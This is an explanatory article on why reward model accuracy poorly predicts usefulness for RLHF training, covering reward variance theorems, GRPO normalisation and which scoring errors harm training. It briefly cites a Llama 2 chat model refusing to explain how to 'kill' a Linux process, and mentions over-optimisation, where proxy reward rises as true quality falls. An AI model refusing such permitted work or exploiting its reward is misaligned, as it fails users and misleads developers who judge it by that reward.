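# Reward model accuracy and its usefulness as a reinforcement learning signal

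## What reward model accuracy measures, and how a reward model is used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's output and returns a single number representing the output's quality. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the last stages in building a chat assistant. The language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that later outputs score higher. Developers use a learned score because qualities such as helpfulness and tact are hard to define with rules, while most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

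In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy, a probability distribution over the possible outputs to a prompt. The ground truth reward is the quality that developers want. Nobody can compute it directly, so training uses a proxy reward, the reward model's score.

Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks correctly. Measuring accuracy requires no reinforcement learning, so it is a convenient way to choose between candidate reward models. But the aim is to train a good policy, and a more accurate reward model may not produce a better one.

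### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions by training it on example prompts and answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model against that reward model.

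The preference data consist of prompts, each with two outputs, one of which a person or another AI model has marked as the better. Call the prompt $x$, the chosen output $y_c$ and the rejected output $y_r$. The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength and sets the probability that a judge prefers one item to another equal to the first item's share of their combined strength. If one writes each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ is the score, the probability becomes

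$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the chosen output scores 2 points above the rejected one, the model assigns the observed choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss rises to 0.69 if the scores are equal, and to 2.13 if the chosen output scores 2 points below the rejected one. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Lambert explains that, in practice, the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal representation of the text into one number.

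With the reward model fixed, the developers train the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. The penalty helps preserve what the policy learned earlier. It also limits over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward still rises while the ground truth reward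 falls.

Most algorithms that optimize this objective are policy gradient methods. In rough outline, the policy generates several outputs for a prompt at each step, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, in the simplest case the average score, from each output's score to get its advantage. It then changes the policy's weights to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The next step uses new outputs from the updated policy.

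Suppose four outputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4, so the step favours the last output, disfavours the first and does neither for the middle two. If all four had scored 0.6, the advantages would all be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the reward on this prompt, however good the outputs were. This is why the reward variance, the spread of the scores over the policy's own outputs, affects how fast the policy learns.

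The algorithms differ mainly in the baseline they use and in how they keep updates stable. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains an additional large network, the value function, to estimate the expected score. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave One Out) works without that network and compares each output's score with the average score of the other outputs to the same prompt. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) also uses an average, taken over the whole group of outputs to the prompt, and in its standard form divides the difference by the spread of the group's scores.

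### Uses that need only a ranking

A reward model can also be used without policy gradient. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The language model's weights don't change, and the size of the winning margin doesn't matter. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

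Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Its loss raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) therefore places DPO among the methods that skip the reward-learning step. Developers can still use a separate reward model to label pairs of new outputs sampled during training. The scores then only determine which output is labeled "chosen" and which "rejected", so their magnitude has no further effect, as in best-of-N. Policy gradient methods, by contrast, use the magnitudes directly in the update.

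### What the accuracy formula leaves out

For a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of outputs, Razin and colleagues define the accuracy of a reward model as

$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r_{\mathrm{RM}})=\mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y'))=\mathrm{sign}(r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y'))\big]\Big],$$

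where $r_{\mathrm{G}}$ is the ground truth reward and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For a set of prompts one takes the mean. The sign function keeps the direction of each difference and discards its size.

A small invented example makes the consequence visible. A policy gives three outputs, A, B and C, with equal probability, and their ground truth rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Three reward models, here named Wide, Narrow and Swapped after their scores, rate the same outputs:

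| Reward model | Scores of A, B, C | Pairs in the right order | Scores minus their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.80, 0.50, 0.20 | 3 of 3 | +0.30, 0, −0.30 |
| Narrow | 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 3 of 3 | +0.01, 0, −0.01 |
| Swapped | 0.50, 0.80, 0.20 | 2 of 3 | 0, +0.30, −0.30 |

Wide and Narrow both have an accuracy of 100%, and both select A in best-of-3. But in a policy gradient step that only subtracts the average, Wide produces an update thirty times as large as Narrow does. Swapped is the least accurate of the three, but it also moves the policy away from C, the worst output, thirty times as strongly as Narrow does, so it removes C faster. If training went on long enough without a KL penalty, Swapped would lead the policy to B, whereas Narrow would lead it to A, the best output.

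In this toy example, Wide and Narrow differ only in scale, because multiplying Narrow's deviations from the average by thirty turns it into Wide. GRPO's division by the spread would do much the same. Researchers therefore put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But rescaling by one constant does not help if a reward model separates outputs well in general but gives similar scores to those the current policy tends to write.

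Accuracy also counts every wrongly ordered pair as one error. Misordering two nearly equal answers lowers a reward model's accuracy as much as ranking a dangerous answer above a good one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies this equal treatment as a limitation, since some deviations from the ground truth do not harm training.

Benchmarks vary in how they apply this definition. The classic format has one chosen and one rejected output per prompt, so random guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one correct output and three incorrect ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%, so percentages from the two formats are not comparable. It averages results over six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In one domain, the questions have several right answers (e.g. "Name a color of the rainbow"), and the score depends on more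 than how the reward model ranks the answers. Part of it depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers.

### Accuracy on whose outputs?

Measured accuracy can depend heavily on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ in the formula. On-policy accuracy uses pairs of outputs sampled from the policy being trained, while off-policy accuracy uses outputs from other sources. Public benchmarks normally measure off-policy accuracy. RewardBench 2, for example, uses outputs from 20 different models and some written by humans. During policy gradient training, the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs. If these differ a good deal from the benchmark's outputs, the published accuracy may be a poor guide to the errors that occur in training.

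Razin and colleagues show how much on-policy and off-policy accuracy can differ. They trained five reward models for the same small policy (Pythia-2.8B), varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from that policy. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward model trained only on the policy's own outputs ordered 66.0% of on-policy pairs and 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly. The one trained only on UltraFeedback pairs reached 58.7% and 76.2%, which gave it the highest off-policy accuracy of the five but the lowest on-policy accuracy.

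The policy changes during training, so on-policy accuracy measured on the starting policy's outputs describes the first steps well but later steps less and less well. The measurement is also specific to one policy, so no public leaderboard could list a single value that applies to every policy.

### A trusted reward model in place of people

Computing either kind of accuracy requires ground truth, which nobody has labelled in advance for on-policy outputs. Asking people to judge each new batch is expensive, so many researchers treat the scores of a strong existing reward model as the ground truth. Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM. They relabelled the preference pairs with its scores, trained their own reward models on the new labels, and evaluated the finished policies with ArmoRM.

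In this setup, the ground truth can score any output at any point in training, so researchers can track proxy and ground truth reward side by side. They can also train a policy directly on the ground truth and see whether training on a proxy does worse, a comparison that is impossible when people provide the ground truth.

The drawback is that "better" now means "better according to ArmoRM". If ArmoRM overrates some feature of style, that feature counts as quality in the experiment. The labels are also more consistent than human ones, since a fixed model's scores don't change from one day to the next. Razin and colleagues repeated their experiments with a different model as ground truth and report similar findings. This makes it less likely that the results depend on a quirk of ArmoRM, but it doesn't show that human judges would agree.

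### The assumption and the first doubts

Choosing reward models by accuracy assumes that a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. The argument for this is sensible but incomplete. If a reward model agrees more often with the ground truth about which of two outputs is better, a change that raises the proxy reward is more likely to raise the ground truth reward too, and the policy has fewer errors to exploit. But as the toy example shows, this argument only covers the direction in which the reward model pushes the policy, not how strongly it does so.

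Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observed in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that very few evaluations of reward models existed, even though people often credited these models with the success of RLHF.

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, called the problem "objective mismatch", a term from model-based reinforcement learning. In that field, an agent learns to predict its environment and plans with those predictions. It is trained to predict accurately, but accurate predictions don't guarantee success at the task. Lambert and Calandra trace the mismatch in RLHF to three habits: engineers treat a rising reward as proof that the model is improving, evaluate the finished model with tests that cover its real uses incompletely, and assume that a trained reward model is suitable to optimise. As a symptom, they cite a Llama 2 chat model that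 refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process.

Lambert and Calandra also note that, in practice, reward models often agree with held-out preference labels in at most 60 to 75% of cases, and they call for research into why the rest disagree. They think DPO leaves the mismatch unresolved, because choosing preference data and evaluating the result remain problems. Their position paper bases its argument on the structure of the pipeline and includes no experiment that varies accuracy and measures the policy.

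Kaufmann and colleagues state the doubt more directly in their survey, saying that improving the reward model's accuracy is in general not sufficient. They cite *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023), which found experimentally that a reward function learned alongside one policy can fail to train a new policy from scratch. This result bears on the assumption only indirectly, because the experiments used small tabular environments and simulated continuous control, not language models, and the failure was in transfer between policies. Still, it suggests that a reward model's usefulness depends partly on the policy it trains, which a single accuracy figure cannot show.

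Even as reward models have improved, it has remained unclear whether a more accurate one is more useful for training. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with similar benchmark results. The policy trained with one kept improving, while the policy trained with the other collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. Malik and colleagues, however, find their benchmark highly correlated with results in best-of-N sampling and a helpful signal for PPO training, provided that the reward model and the policy come from the same family of language models.

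## Proofs that the spread of rewards limits the speed of learning

Lambert and Calandra suspected that an accurate reward model can still train a policy badly, but they gave no mechanism for this. Razin and colleagues prove that one exists. They show that the time a policy needs to gain a given amount of ground truth reward while training on a proxy reward model depends on how far apart the model's scores are for the outputs the policy tends to produce, and accuracy does not measure these distances.

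### Two formulas for reward variance

For a policy $\pi_\theta$ and a prompt $x$, reward variance is the average squared distance between an output's score and the mean score:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y')]\big)^2\Big].$$

It also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs drawn independently from the policy:

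$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)]=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

The second formula makes the relation to accuracy plain. Accuracy keeps only the sign of each such difference and variance only its size, so knowing one tells you little about the other. The pairs in the variance formula always come from the policy, so the same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another. (In reinforcement learning, "variance" more often means the noise in gradient estimates, which is a different quantity.)

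Multiplying all rewards by $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$. The proofs assume that all rewards lie between −1 and 1 so that scale alone doesn't decide the comparison.

### How a narrow spread flattens the objective

Policy gradient methods move the policy's parameters along the gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. The length of the gradient is the rate of that rise, so when the gradient is short, the objective is nearly flat and progress is slow.

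The effect of reward variance is easiest to see in a tabular policy, which stores one adjustable number, a logit, for every possible output to every prompt. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If there is no KL penalty, the gradient for the logit of output $y$ is

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-V(x)\big],$$

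where $V(x)$ is the average score of the policy's outputs. Call this the push on $y$. It is small if $y$ is rare or if its score is close to the average. With low variance, every output falls under at least one of these conditions, since common outputs must score close to the average and only rare ones can score far from it. Razin and colleagues show that the absolute sizes of all the pushes add up to at most the standard deviation of the rewards, the square root of the variance.

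In a hypothetical case, a policy has four possible outputs. Their true order, from worst to best, is D, A, B, C. The policy mostly writes A and B, sometimes C and almost never D.

| Output | Probability | Model 1: score | Model 1: push | Model 2: score | Model 2: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.98 | −0.0029 | 0 | −0.0299 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.99 | +0.0017 | −0.1 | −0.0639 |
| C | 0.0999 | 1 | +0.0014 | 1 | +0.0939 |
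| D | 0.0001 | −1 | −0.0002 | −1 | −0.0001 |

Model 1 orders all six pairs correctly. Model 2 reverses A and B, so its accuracy is 5/6. But the reward variance is about 0.0004 under Model 1 and 0.10 under Model 2, and the push on C, the best output, is 66 times as strong under Model 2. Model 2's error slightly strengthens the push on C, which would fall to 0.086 if B's reward were +0.1 instead of −0.1.

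Both models use the whole range from −1 to 1. In Model 1, nearly all of that range separates D from the other outputs, a distinction that hardly matters for a policy that produces D once in 10,000 outputs.

A real language model produces its output token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and all outputs share the same parameters. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that a small spread flattens the objective there too:

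$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\;\le\;6\,L\,J\cdot\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]^{1/3}.$$

$L$ is the length of the output in tokens, and $J$ measures how strongly the network's logits respond to a change in its parameters. The proof divides the outputs by whether their reward lies within some distance $c$ of the average. A constant reward produces no gradient, so outputs within that distance contribute at most $2LJc$. Outputs further away may each contribute a lot, but by Chebyshev's inequality their total probability is at most $\mathrm{Var}/c^2$, which limits their contribution to $4LJ\cdot\mathrm{Var}/c^2$. Setting $c=\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$ and adding the two bounds gives the result.

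The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so the gradient can vanish even when all the policy's outputs are bad. The result also applies to PPO, whose objective has the same gradient at the start of each iteration.

Razin and colleagues' 2023 paper examined seven text-generation datasets to see how often this happens, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with low average reward and almost no spread. One was ToTTo, where the task is to describe a table in a sentence. The pretrained model often continued the input text instead, so nearly everything it wrote scored equally badly. Across the three datasets, reinforcement learning changed the rewards on these low-reward, low-spread prompts less than on others.

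Poor exploration could also explain this, since a policy can't learn from good outputs that it never samples. To rule this out, the same researchers used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several labels per example. For some examples, they then rewarded only a label outside that set. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training on the correct label quickly did. They also proved that, for a simplified linear model, reinforcement learning takes time at least on the order of $1/\mathrm{Var}$, while supervised training takes time on the order of the logarithm of the inverse standard deviation.

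In these classification experiments, the spread of rewards was low because the policy rarely produced good outputs. The experiments don't test a reward model that, like Model 1, gives similar scores to outputs of different quality.

### Why the gradient stays small

A small gradient at the start doesn't yet prove that learning is slow, because the gradient might grow quickly once training begins. The 2025 paper closes this gap. The variance changes only as the policy moves, and the policy moves no faster than the gradient allows, which in turn depends on the variance. Razin and colleagues derive from this a limit on the variance's own growth:

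$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{Var}(t)\;\le\;24\,L^2J^2\,\mathrm{Var}(t)^{4/3}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(t)$ is the average over the training prompts, and $J$ is now the largest value that the network's sensitivity takes during training. A variance that obeys this inequality can't become large before a time proportional to $\mathrm{Var}(0)^{-1/3}$. The argument still holds with the KL penalty, which is subtracted from the reward before the variance is taken. The policy equals its frozen copy at the start, so the penalty is zero and $\mathrm{Var}(0)$ is the variance of the reward model's output alone.

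The theorem that follows concerns $t_\gamma$, the first time at which the average reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$:

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\min\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\;1-e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{S}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot\mid x')}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x',y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of training prompts, $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the starting policy and $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Without a penalty, the second term in the minimum is 1. If the average variance falls to a thousandth of its value, the guaranteed minimum time rises tenfold. The bound holds for any reward with values between −1 and 1, so a narrow spread in the proxy reward also delays gains in ground truth reward, however accurate the proxy is.

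For tabular policies the paper contains a sharper version, with the exponent −1/2 and the variance of the single prompt in place of the average. Applied to the four outputs above, with one training prompt, a gain of 0.1 takes at least 4.7 units of time under Model 1 and at least 0.31 under Model 2. (A unit of time is what a single step with learning rate 1 would cover.)

The theorem gives minimum times, so it doesn't guarantee that high variance makes learning fast. *MMR1* (2025) uses reward variance to choose training prompts. It shows that under REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. But this improvement is in the reward used for training, so if the reward model is wrong, high variance can also make the policy learn bad outputs faster.

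### An accurate reward model can be slower than an inaccurate one

Since accuracy doesn't determine variance, Razin and colleagues can construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes learning as slow as they like. It ranks the outputs the starting policy is likely to write correctly but gives them almost the same score, and it uses the rest of the range for outputs the policy almost never writes. Model 1 is a mild example.

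The other reward model in the comparison is almost completely wrong. It gives a high score to one good output, $y^\gamma$, whose ground truth reward exceeds the policy's average by more than $\gamma$. It scores all other outputs far lower and orders every pair among them incorrectly. Only pairs that contain $y^\gamma$ can be ordered correctly, so its accuracy is at most $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible outputs, or 0.2% with 1,000 possible outputs. The policy's average ground truth reward still rises by $\gamma$ within a time of the order of $1/\pi_{\theta(0)}(y^\gamma\mid x)$.

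This upper limit is harder to prove than that the accurate model is slow, because the objective is not concave and a small gradient could stall the policy partway through training. The proof tracks the probability of $y^\gamma$ during training and shows that it grows rapidly if $y^\gamma$ scores sufficiently far above everything else and the KL penalty is weak enough.

The result is less paradoxical than the extreme accuracies make it look. The inaccurate model correctly ranks a good output above the rest, which is the only comparison training needs, and its errors concern outputs that the policy stops producing during training anyway. The full theorem is more useful because it covers almost any two levels of accuracy, measured on any distribution of pairs. At nearly every level, some reward models produce fast learning and others slow learning. The theorem does not imply that accurate reward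 models tend to produce slow learning.

Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model for training depends on the initial policy. Suppose two outputs are both good. One reward model gives a high score only to the first output and the same low score to everything else, and another does the same for the second. A policy that already writes the first output fairly often learns quickly from the reward model that gives it the high score. The other reward model gives nearly all of this policy's outputs the same score, so learning can take arbitrarily long. The result reverses for a policy that already writes the second output fairly often. All these policies start with the same average ground truth reward, so the difference in learning speed isn't due to one policy starting out better.

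One policy might usually solve equations by substitution and another by elimination. A reward model that could recognise good solutions only when they used elimination would give the first policy almost nothing to learn from.

### Best-of-N reverses the ranking

A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. It ranks any set of candidates in the same order as the ground truth, so its top-scoring candidate is also the best one under the ground truth. No other reward model can do better, because the candidates are the same.

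In the example, Model 1 always selects the best of the sampled outputs. Model 2 also does so when the samples include C, but when they include A and B without C, it selects A instead of B. With four samples, this happens in about 57% of cases. Model 2 is therefore clearly worse for best-of-4, although it moves a policy towards C 66 times as strongly in the first steps of training.

### What the assumptions leave out

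All three theorems assume that the gradient is exact, meaning it is averaged over every possible output, and that training steps are infinitely small. Assuming infinitely small steps is fairly mild, because RLHF normally uses small learning rates. Assuming exact gradients is less realistic, since training estimates the gradient from a few sampled outputs per prompt.

The minimum-time theorem covers any network that generates text token by token, but both comparisons between reward models cover only tabular policies. Raising the probability of one good answer usually makes similar answers more likely in a neural network, though not in a tabular policy, and training a network on one prompt also affects its answers to others. A network may therefore improve on a prompt with low reward variance by learning from other prompts. The minimum-time theorem allows for this because it uses the variance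 averaged over the whole training set.

For outputs of 500 tokens, the constant $8L^2$ is two million, so the guaranteed minimum time is very short unless the variance is tiny. The bound for the fast case is also loose. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, $1/\pi_{\theta(0)}(y^\gamma\mid x)$ is about $10^{30}$. The theorems establish how learning time can depend on variance, but they can't be used to predict how many steps a real policy needs. Razin and colleagues concede that $J$ could in theory grow during training and offset a low variance, though in their experiments variance correlated strongly with the gain in reward.

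The theorems also concern the time to a first gain of $\gamma$, not the policy that emerges after long training. Developers usually train for only a few epochs (passes through the prompts), so the early phase matters. But the errors of an inaccurate reward model can do more damage over a longer run.

### Does normalisation remove the problem?

If the scores lie too close together, spreading them out may help, depending on what is scaled and why the variance is low.

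Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a constant has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. In the example, multiplying Model 1's scores by about 15 would match Model 2's standard deviation, but the push on C would still be less than a quarter of Model 2's, because about 90% of Model 1's variance comes from D. Matching the push on C would require a factor of 66, which would give D an advantage of about −131 on the rare occasions when the policy wrote it.

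Razin and colleagues tried scaling the reward in preliminary experiments, and it didn't change the trends they had observed. This is expected with Adam, the usual optimiser, because it divides each parameter's update by a running measure of that parameter's recent gradients, so a constant factor in the reward mostly cancels out.

Adam doesn't solve this problem when some prompts have much lower reward variance than others, because it scales the gradient of the whole batch. If one prompt contributes a gradient of 0.09 and another 0.0014, the second prompt's share stays negligible after scaling. If all prompts had equally low variance, Adam would largely make up for the small gradient by taking larger steps. Razin and colleagues used Adam in their 2023 experiments and still found slow learning on low-variance prompts. Raising the learning rate didn't help either. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering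 dataset, the default rate gave a training reward of 0.10, and rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times as high gave between 0.01 and 0.05. A preliminary round of supervised fine-tuning raised the reward to 0.54, because the policy then produced some good outputs to reinforce.

In theory, natural policy gradient would remove the flat regions, but it requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, which is impractical for a language model.

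GRPO comes closer to a solution because it divides by the standard deviation separately for each prompt. Suppose a group of eight outputs contains A four times, B three times and C once. Before the division, C's advantage is 0.014 under Model 1 and 0.91 under Model 2. Afterwards, it is 1.98 and 2.62, so the ratio between the models has shrunk from 66:1 to 1.3:1. Model 1 also correctly favours B over A. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The update then depends on the reward model only through its ranking, just as accuracy does, so on-policy accuracy is again the natural measure.

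So GRPO largely removes the slowdown in the construction where an accurate reward model compresses the scores of common outputs. It helps much less when the variance is low because the policy hardly ever writes a good output. Suppose the reward is pass-or-fail and the policy passes with probability $p$, so the reward variance is $p(1-p)$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in the limit of large groups, the gradient for a prompt is proportional to $p(1-p)$ without GRPO's division by the standard deviation and to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. At $p=0.0001$, the gradient is 2,500 times smaller than at $p=0.5$ without the division and 50 times smaller with it, so the prompt contributes little even with the division.

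Real groups are small, which makes the problem worse. With $p=0.0001$ and eight outputs, more than 99.9% of groups contain no success. All rewards in such a group are equal, so the standard deviation is zero and there is nothing to rescale. According to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), even groups with both passes and failures give a biased estimate of the advantage, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales the estimate without removing the bias. The theorem that different policies need different reward models depends on this kind of rarity, so GRPO's division affects it much less than it affects the theorem about accuracy. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory held in experiments with both GRPO and RLOO.

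Their main objection to rescaling is sampling noise. They argue that the expected gradient is tiny when the reward variance is low, so an estimate from a few samples may consist mostly of noise, which scaling amplifies. This argument is only partly convincing, because the noise can shrink along with the signal. *MMR1* shows that, with the average score as baseline, the noise in the gradient estimate is proportional to the spread of the rewards, up to factors that depend on the model. In the four-output example, the push on C estimated from a single sampled output has a mean of 0.0014 and a standard deviation of 0.0043 under Model 1, against 0.094 and 0.25 under Model 2. The ratio of signal to noise is about a third under Model 1 and only slightly higher under Model 2, so scaling up Model 1's gradient in this example would give an estimate almost as reliable as Model 2's.

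The objection is stronger for noise that doesn't shrink with the score differences. A reward model's scores also vary with irrelevant features such as phrasing. If this adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each score, Model 1 will score C below A in about 24% of comparisons, while Model 2 will almost never do so. GRPO's division would give these reversed differences full weight. Model 1 would no longer be perfectly accurate, since the errors would show up in an accuracy test on the policy's own outputs, but they might not show up on a benchmark whose outputs lie further apart.

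The KL penalty also limits how much a policy can learn from compressed scores, however long it trains. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\lambda=0.05$, even unlimited training on Model 1 would raise the probability of C only from 10% to about 13%, whereas Model 2 would raise it to nearly 100%. A developer can correct this by weakening the penalty, but the same weight applies to every prompt, and the scores may be compressed on only some of them. Razin and colleagues leave open how best to raise the variance. Besides combining rescaling with more samples per prompt, they suggest training the reward model to put a larger margin between good and bad outputs.

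## Proofs about which scoring errors harm training

The variance theorems explain why training can be slow even when the reward model ranks outputs correctly. Neither they nor accuracy, which counts every misranking equally, can show which wrong scores harm training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues address this question by working out which outputs gain probability during policy gradient training. They call a wrong score harmful if it slows or reverses the rise in ground truth reward, benign if it has little effect, and beneficial if it makes ground truth reward rise faster than a correct score would.

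### How an output gains probability

For a single prompt and a tabular policy, the push described in the previous section follows from the way the softmax function shares out probability. Raising the logit $\theta_y$ of one output makes that output more probable and all others less probable:

$$\frac{\partial \pi(z)}{\partial \theta_y}=\pi(z)\big(\mathbb{1}[z=y]-\pi(y)\big).$$

Multiplying by the training rewards $r(z)$ and summing over all outputs gives $\partial V/\partial\theta_y=\pi(y)\,r(y)-\pi(y)\,V$, where $V$ is the average score. If training follows this gradient in very small steps, the logit changes at the rate

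$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-V\big],$$

which is the output's probability times its advantage.

A rising logit doesn't guarantee a rising probability, because the probabilities must sum to one. The relative growth rate of an output's probability is its own push minus the average push:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\pi(y)=\pi(y)\big[r(y)-V\big]-\sum_z\pi(z)^2\big[r(z)-V\big].$$

A common output with a modest advantage can therefore crowd out a rare output with a larger one.

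### Errors that do little harm

A wrong score usually does no harm if it is below the policy's starting average. With exact gradients and very small steps, the average score $V$ never falls, so an output that starts below it gets a negative push throughout training. If the average is 0.2, scoring a rude answer −0.9 instead of −0.4 makes little difference, since the policy stops giving that answer either way. The exception is the best output, because too low a score makes the policy stop producing it too.

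Whether an error is benign in this way depends on the policy. If a rude answer scores −0.1, training makes it less likely under a policy whose outputs average 0.2, but can make it more likely under a weaker policy whose outputs average −0.5. The wrong score can also affect the speed of learning, because it changes $V$ and therefore the advantage of every other output.

Wrong scores for very rare outputs also do little harm at first, because the push is proportional to the output's probability. One might expect this simply because training almost never samples such outputs. Shang and colleagues prove that it holds even with exact gradients, to which every output contributes. Suppose that the proxy and the ground truth differ only on a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of outputs, by at most $\Delta$. In the tabular case, the policies trained on the two rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$ in the probability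 of any set of outputs until time $T$, provided that

$$\pi_0(\mathcal{Z})\;\le\;\frac{2\,\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10T}},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy.

### A mediocre output can hold up training

The beneficial errors occur on outputs that are acceptable but not the best. In their simulations, Shang and colleagues give the best output a reward of 1, a mediocre output 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose there is only one bad output and the policy starts with a probability of 0.05 for the best output, 0.60 for the mediocre one and 0.35 for the bad one. The table compares one gradient step, with a learning rate of 1, under the correct scores and under scores that wrongly give the mediocre output −1.

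| Output | Ground truth reward | Starting probability | Push, correct scores | Probability after the step | Push, mediocre output scored −1 | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.05 | +0.041 | 0.045 | +0.095 | 0.057 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 0.60 | +0.372 | 0.754 | −0.060 | 0.590 |
| Bad | −1 | 0.35 | −0.413 | 0.201 | −0.035 | 0.353 |

Under the correct scores, the average is 0.18, so the best output has an advantage of 0.82 and the mediocre one 0.62. But the mediocre output is twelve times as common, so its logit rises nine times as fast, and the best output loses probability even though its own logit rises. Under the wrong scores, the average is −0.90 and only the best output scores above it.

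The difference grows with repeated steps. Under the correct scores, the best output's probability falls to about 1% after about 130 steps, while the mediocre output has almost all the rest. The best output needs roughly 500 steps to match the mediocre one. Under the wrong scores, the best output has half the probability after nine steps. The wrong scores are still less accurate, because they tie the mediocre output with the bad one and so order only two of the three pairs correctly.

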